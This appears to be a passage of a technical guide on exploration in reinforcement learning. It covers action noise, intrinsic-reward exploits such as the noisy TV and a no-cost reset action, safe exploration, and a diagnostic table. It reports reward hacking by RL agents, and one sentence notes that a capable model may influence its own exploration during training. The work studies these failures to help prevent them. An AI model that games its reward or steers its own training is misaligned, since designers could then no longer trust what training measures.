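Drawing the noise once per episode, as with parameter noise, keeps the random steps from cancelling out. An agent that flipped one coin at the start and kept going in that direction would cross the chain half the time, whatever its length.

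*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses a chain with a reward only at the far right. Until the agent first gets there, it has no reason to rate either action higher, so epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration both choose uniformly at random, whatever the value of ε or the temperature. More noise therefore doesn't help the agent find the reward.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) gives the agent N + 9 steps per episode on a chain of N states, slightly more than it needs, and counts the chain as solved after 100 perfect episodes. The paper's lower bound for any exploration that doesn't plan ahead is 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes. That is 611 episodes for 20 states and about 524,000 for 30, compared with the 2,000 episodes each algorithm was given.

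*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) proposes randomising the ratings instead of the actions. The agent draws one plausible set of ratings, given its data so far, and acts greedily on it. Ratings based on little data vary a lot between draws, so in some episodes the far end gets a high rating and the agent heads straight for it. The agent also stops trying actions that it already knows to be bad, which epsilon-greedy exploration never does. It has to keep the same draw for a while, though. In the 2016 experiments, an otherwise identical agent that drew new ratings at every step did not scale to long chains.

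A much simpler fix, used in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020), is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps. The agent still starts exploring with probability ε. Suppose there are four actions, ε = 0.1 and every duration from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each time the agent decides whether to explore, it starts a run of at least ten steps to the left with probability 0.025 × 11/20, or about 1 in 73. If it drew a new action at every step instead, the probability of ten exploratory moves to the left in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁶.

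Dabney and colleagues found that many distributions of durations improved exploration across a large set of tasks. They also warned against fixed durations, because if every run lasts a multiple of five steps, a purely exploring agent on a one-way chain can choose a new action only at every fifth state.

Like parameter noise, repetition mainly helps the agent find repetitive behaviour, including repetitive exploits.

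### Mountain car and the choice of noise

In continuous control, designers usually add random noise to each action. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy et al., 2022) shows that learning depends heavily on the kind of noise. Its first example is mountain car without a decoy, in which a weak car must swing back and forth to build up enough energy to climb out of a valley. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses reward for every push, in proportion to the square of its force. Doing nothing scores zero, which is better than pushing without reaching the goal, so it is a local optimum.

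They compared independent Gaussian noise with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value is a slightly changed copy of the last:

new noise = (1 − 0.0015) × old noise + 0.1σ × (a standard Gaussian draw).

With these settings, the correlation between two values takes about 460 steps to fall by half, so successive pushes mostly point the same way.

Before training, the two kinds of noise gave nearly the same average return, −30.2 and −30.4. But by the median of ten runs, all three algorithms tested solved the task with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and failed with Gaussian noise. The return of an untrained random policy is therefore a poor guide to whether its noise will work.

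Hollenstein and colleagues then ran 14,400 experiments, covering six tasks, four algorithms, five noise scales, three schedules, two noise types and 20 seeds. Correlated noise generally covered more of the state space, but neither type was better overall. The correlations in this table come from runs with constant noise:

| Task | Correlation of noise scale with performance | Better noise type | Best-ranked scale |
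|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 0.58 | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 1.7 |
| Inverted-Pendulum-Swingup | 0.27 | No clear difference | 0.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | −0.35 | No clear difference | 0.5 |
| Reacher | −0.56 | Gaussian | 0.1 |
| Walker2D | −0.81 | No clear difference | 0.1 |
| Hopper | −0.87 | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 0.1 |

More noise helped on the two tasks where the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. On the other four, the reward already gives useful feedback after each movement, and more noise mostly made the data worse. So more exploration does not always help, even when there is no exploit to find.

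Hollenstein and colleagues found that noise scale explained more of the variation in performance than noise type or schedule on nearly every task. It accounted for 66% of the variation on Hopper. On Reacher, noise type mattered as much as scale. Reducing the noise during training beat constant noise on four of the six tasks and made results more consistent on four. The performance measure averages over all of training, so it favours settings that produce early learning and may undervalue noise that helps later. For a first attempt, the researchers suggest a scale between 0.1 and 0.9 and a decreasing schedule.

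Later work uses coloured noise to vary the correlation continuously. An exponent β sets how strongly slow changes dominate. White noise has β = 0 and no correlation, pink noise has β = 1, and red noise has β = 2. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) reports that pink noise has become the recommended default for continuous control. In its robot-learning experiments, red noise was statistically tied with the best strategies and gave the smoothest movement. Shifting towards red noise during training halved the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) without affecting learning.

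*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) reports that in simulated two-dimensional walks, red noise was so correlated that the paths tended to get stuck at the edges. The paper concludes that the best noise colour depends on what the task requires.

A designer can detect both problems by plotting the states the agent visits, but simple measures of coverage can mislead. If an agent gets stuck at two opposite edges of the state space, a box drawn around its positions covers the whole space, even though it has never visited the middle. Hollenstein and colleagues instead measure how evenly the visited states are spread.

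### When the exploration bonus becomes the exploit

Random actions don't take account of what the agent has already seen. An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, adds a payment for novelty to the training reward, so the agent learns to seek new situations. Common versions include:

- A count bonus of 1/√n the nth time the agent sees an observation, which pays 1 at first and 0.1 at the hundredth sighting.
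- A surprise bonus of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation.
- A prediction-error bonus, equal to the distance between the predicted observation and the real one.

A television showing random static can defeat all of these bonuses. Suppose it has 50 pixels, each black or white at random. There are about 10¹⁵ possible pictures, so almost every picture is new and earns the full count bonus. Each picture also earns 50 bits of surprise, however long the agent has been watching. If the agent predicts grey for every pixel, its squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel.

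*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains this "noisy TV" problem by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. The bonus should reward the agent for reducing epistemic uncertainty, but it also rewards the agent for encountering aleatoric uncertainty, whether the television was already on or the agent switched it on by accident.

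The bonus is a proxy for learning, and watching static exploits that proxy. This exploit can easily be the global optimum, in which case longer training would make the agent better at finding the television. For example, if the bonus averages 1 per step and has a weight of 0.01, watching for 1,000 steps earns 10, which is more than a task reward of 1.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several bonuses in a world that is half predictable and half random. Raw prediction error failed completely. A count bonus faded equally in every cell, whether or not there was anything to learn, so the agent kept spending a lot of time in the random half. Random Network Distillation rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. When the network received the television's pixels, each new picture produced a new error and the agent got stuck in the same way. When the network received only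 the agent's position, the agent did better, but late in training still spent only 52.8% of its time in the predictable half.

In an earlier, simpler demonstration of this failure, Aslanides (2016, *AIXIJS*) put a tile that emitted random observations next to the starting point of a 10 × 10 gridworld. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third agent was rewarded for information gain, which is how much an observation changed its beliefs about the environment. It ignored the tile and explored normally.

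Information gain also has a weakness, because it depends on which possibilities the agent considers. In an ordinary gridworld without the noise tile, the third agent explored 98.8% of the reachable cells on average when it held separate beliefs about each cell. It explored 77.2% when its model assumed that only the location of a single reward dispenser was unknown. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random.

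Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* what an agent would do if it maximised intrinsic rewards perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and keeping the display on. The display shows a digit that the agent controls and a random colour, and the agent already knows how it works. The agent will hear the alarm if it rings in either case, so inspecting is strictly more informative.

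The surprise bonus is nevertheless larger if the agent keeps the display on. With the probabilities that Viteri and colleagues use, the agent expects 2 bits of surprise from the first observation whether or not it inspects. If it inspects, it expects 1 more bit from the alarm. If it keeps the display on, it expects 2 more bits from the alarm and another bit every time the display changes colour. They prove that every policy that maximises the discounted surprise bonus skips the inspection. The count bonus gives the same result over any horizon of at least 64 steps. A reward for empowerment, the influence that the agent's actions can have on a future observation, also gives this result, because the agent controls the digit.

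Even rewards for changes in belief can encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities and the bonus is the total change in their probabilities. Learning the answer at once moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, which earns a bonus of 1. If weak clues instead move each probability up or down by 0.1 at a time, it takes 16 clues on average for one possibility to reach 0.9. This earns a bonus of 3.2, although the agent ends up less certain. Viteri and colleagues show that the path of learning can affect the reward more than what the agent finally knows. Total information gain without discounting avoids this problem if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability.

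These results concern perfect optimisers, so a real agent may do better or worse. Metoyer (2026) notes in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that when Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a television whose channels it could change, the agent learned drastically more slowly but sometimes still succeeded.

One practical remedy is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning how much its predictions improve. Random static then yields no reward on average, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. This requires a good estimate of progress. *Curiosity-Critic* found that an older method, which judged improvement from a single sample, falsely rewarded noise and could do worse than random wandering. An exploration bonus may also be unnecessary. Dabney and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which some sophisticated methods performed similarly to one another on hard exploration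 problems and significantly worse than epsilon-greedy exploration elsewhere.

### A searched reward and a reset action

A designer can search for an intrinsic reward that makes agents learn well instead of writing one by hand. Metoyer tested whether a reward found this way would also resist an exploit that was absent during the search. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The agent earned reward when its total need fell. The search used 1,560 training runs on two gridworld tasks with keys and doors.

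The selected reward worked well at first. On DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, all 20 runs solved the task, compared with 8 of 20 using the task reward alone. On a task the search had never used, average success over training rose from 0.4% to 45.7%, although only 4 of 20 runs met the standard for solving it.

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey-8x8 with one extra action, which set every need to zero at no cost:

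| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 82.9% | 13.6% |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Intrinsic return per episode (maximum 0.640) | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Policy entropy at the end (maximum 1.946) | 0.387 | 1.516 |

The agents gained only 0.045 in intrinsic return and mostly stopped solving the task. Their average success rate was also lower than the 28.6% achieved by agents that had only the task reward, though the two groups used different random seeds.

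The result looks more like a local optimum than a global one, because an agent that used the reset and then solved the task would earn more than one that only used the reset. Without the reset, picking up objects and operating doors earned reward, so the needs had led the agent towards the key and the door. Once the reset had given the same reward in one step, the needs no longer guided the agent that way. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

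Entropy would have been misleading in these runs too. The failing agents were still acting almost at random at the end, which could be mistaken for the effect of too high an entropy coefficient. The number of resets was also ambiguous, because late in training agents used the reset action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing uniformly among seven actions. The clearest warning was that intrinsic return was near its maximum while task success stayed low.

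Metoyer recommends that the search environments include any exploits the designer can anticipate. The experiment covers one selected reward, one task and a reset with no penalty, so it doesn't show how often rewards found by search fail. But selection didn't protect against this shortcut, because no candidate reward had been tested with the shortcut available.

### Damage while learning

An agent that explores at random can do harm long before training ends. If a robot works beside a ledge and one of its four actions takes it over the edge, then with ε = 0.1 it has a 2.5% chance of a random fall at each step and a 92% chance of at least one in 100 steps. With ε = 0.01, the chance over 100 steps is still 22%. A Sarsa agent learns to stay away from the ledge because its value estimates account for its random actions, but usually only after it has fallen.

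Many exploration methods assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. This assumption is called ergodicity, and it means that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. It fails for a helicopter that can crash, because no policy returns a crashed helicopter to flight. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines an exploration policy as δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy brings it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

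The same state may be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so a list of forbidden states can't replace this definition. An agent can also get trapped even when a route back exists. If the only route is on the left in half of the possible worlds and on the right in the others, an agent that can't tell which world it is in may choose wrongly.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. They replace the uncertain environment with its average and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The planner first finds the best way home, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the safety level.

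This rules out some policies that are actually safe. In one gridworld, the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level. Moving east would strand it if an unseen square has one particular height out of five possible ones, so the move is 80% safe. The method doubles the estimated risk and treats the move as 60% safe. At δ = 1 the agent doesn't go east, even though there is much more to discover there.

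They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The last column gives the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy:

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. But among the constrained rovers, those with stricter safety levels learned less, and a level of 1.0 was impossible. A constraint based on the average terrain without the uncertainty penalty did as badly as no constraint. These results come from simulations of one area, so the best safety level could differ elsewhere.

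A strict constraint can keep the agent from discovering the intended behaviour if that behaviour requires a step the agent can't undo. It can also keep the agent from finding an exploit that lies beyond such a step, but it doesn't prevent reversible exploits. In Boat Race, the agent can always return to its starting position after stepping on and off one arrow tile, so the constraint would allow this exploit at any safety level. A designer who needs to limit both damage and reward hacking therefore has to check the reward separately.

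### Symptoms and checks

A sufficiently capable model may itself influence which behaviours it tries during training, so low exploration is not always a matter of settings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Return stays at the level of doing nothing, and the agent rarely gets far from its start | Independent random moves cancel out | Plot the visited states, then try correlated noise or repeated actions |
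| The agent spends most of its time at the edges of the state space | Noise is too correlated or too large | Compare the visited states with an even spread, then reduce the correlation and the scale separately |
| Coverage grows with the noise scale, but performance falls | The task needs only local exploration | Try a smaller scale and a decreasing schedule |
| The bonus stays high in one place while task reward is flat | The agent is watching a source of randomness | Switch off the source, or test whether the agent's predictions there are improving |
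| Intrinsic return is near its maximum, but task success is low | A shortcut pays the bonus directly | Remove the suspected action and train again |
| New observations stop suddenly while much remains unexplored | The agent has made a mistake it can't undo | Test whether it can return to the start from the states it reaches |
| A safety-constrained agent never enters a promising region | The constraint is too strict or overestimates the risk | Lower the safety level in simulation |
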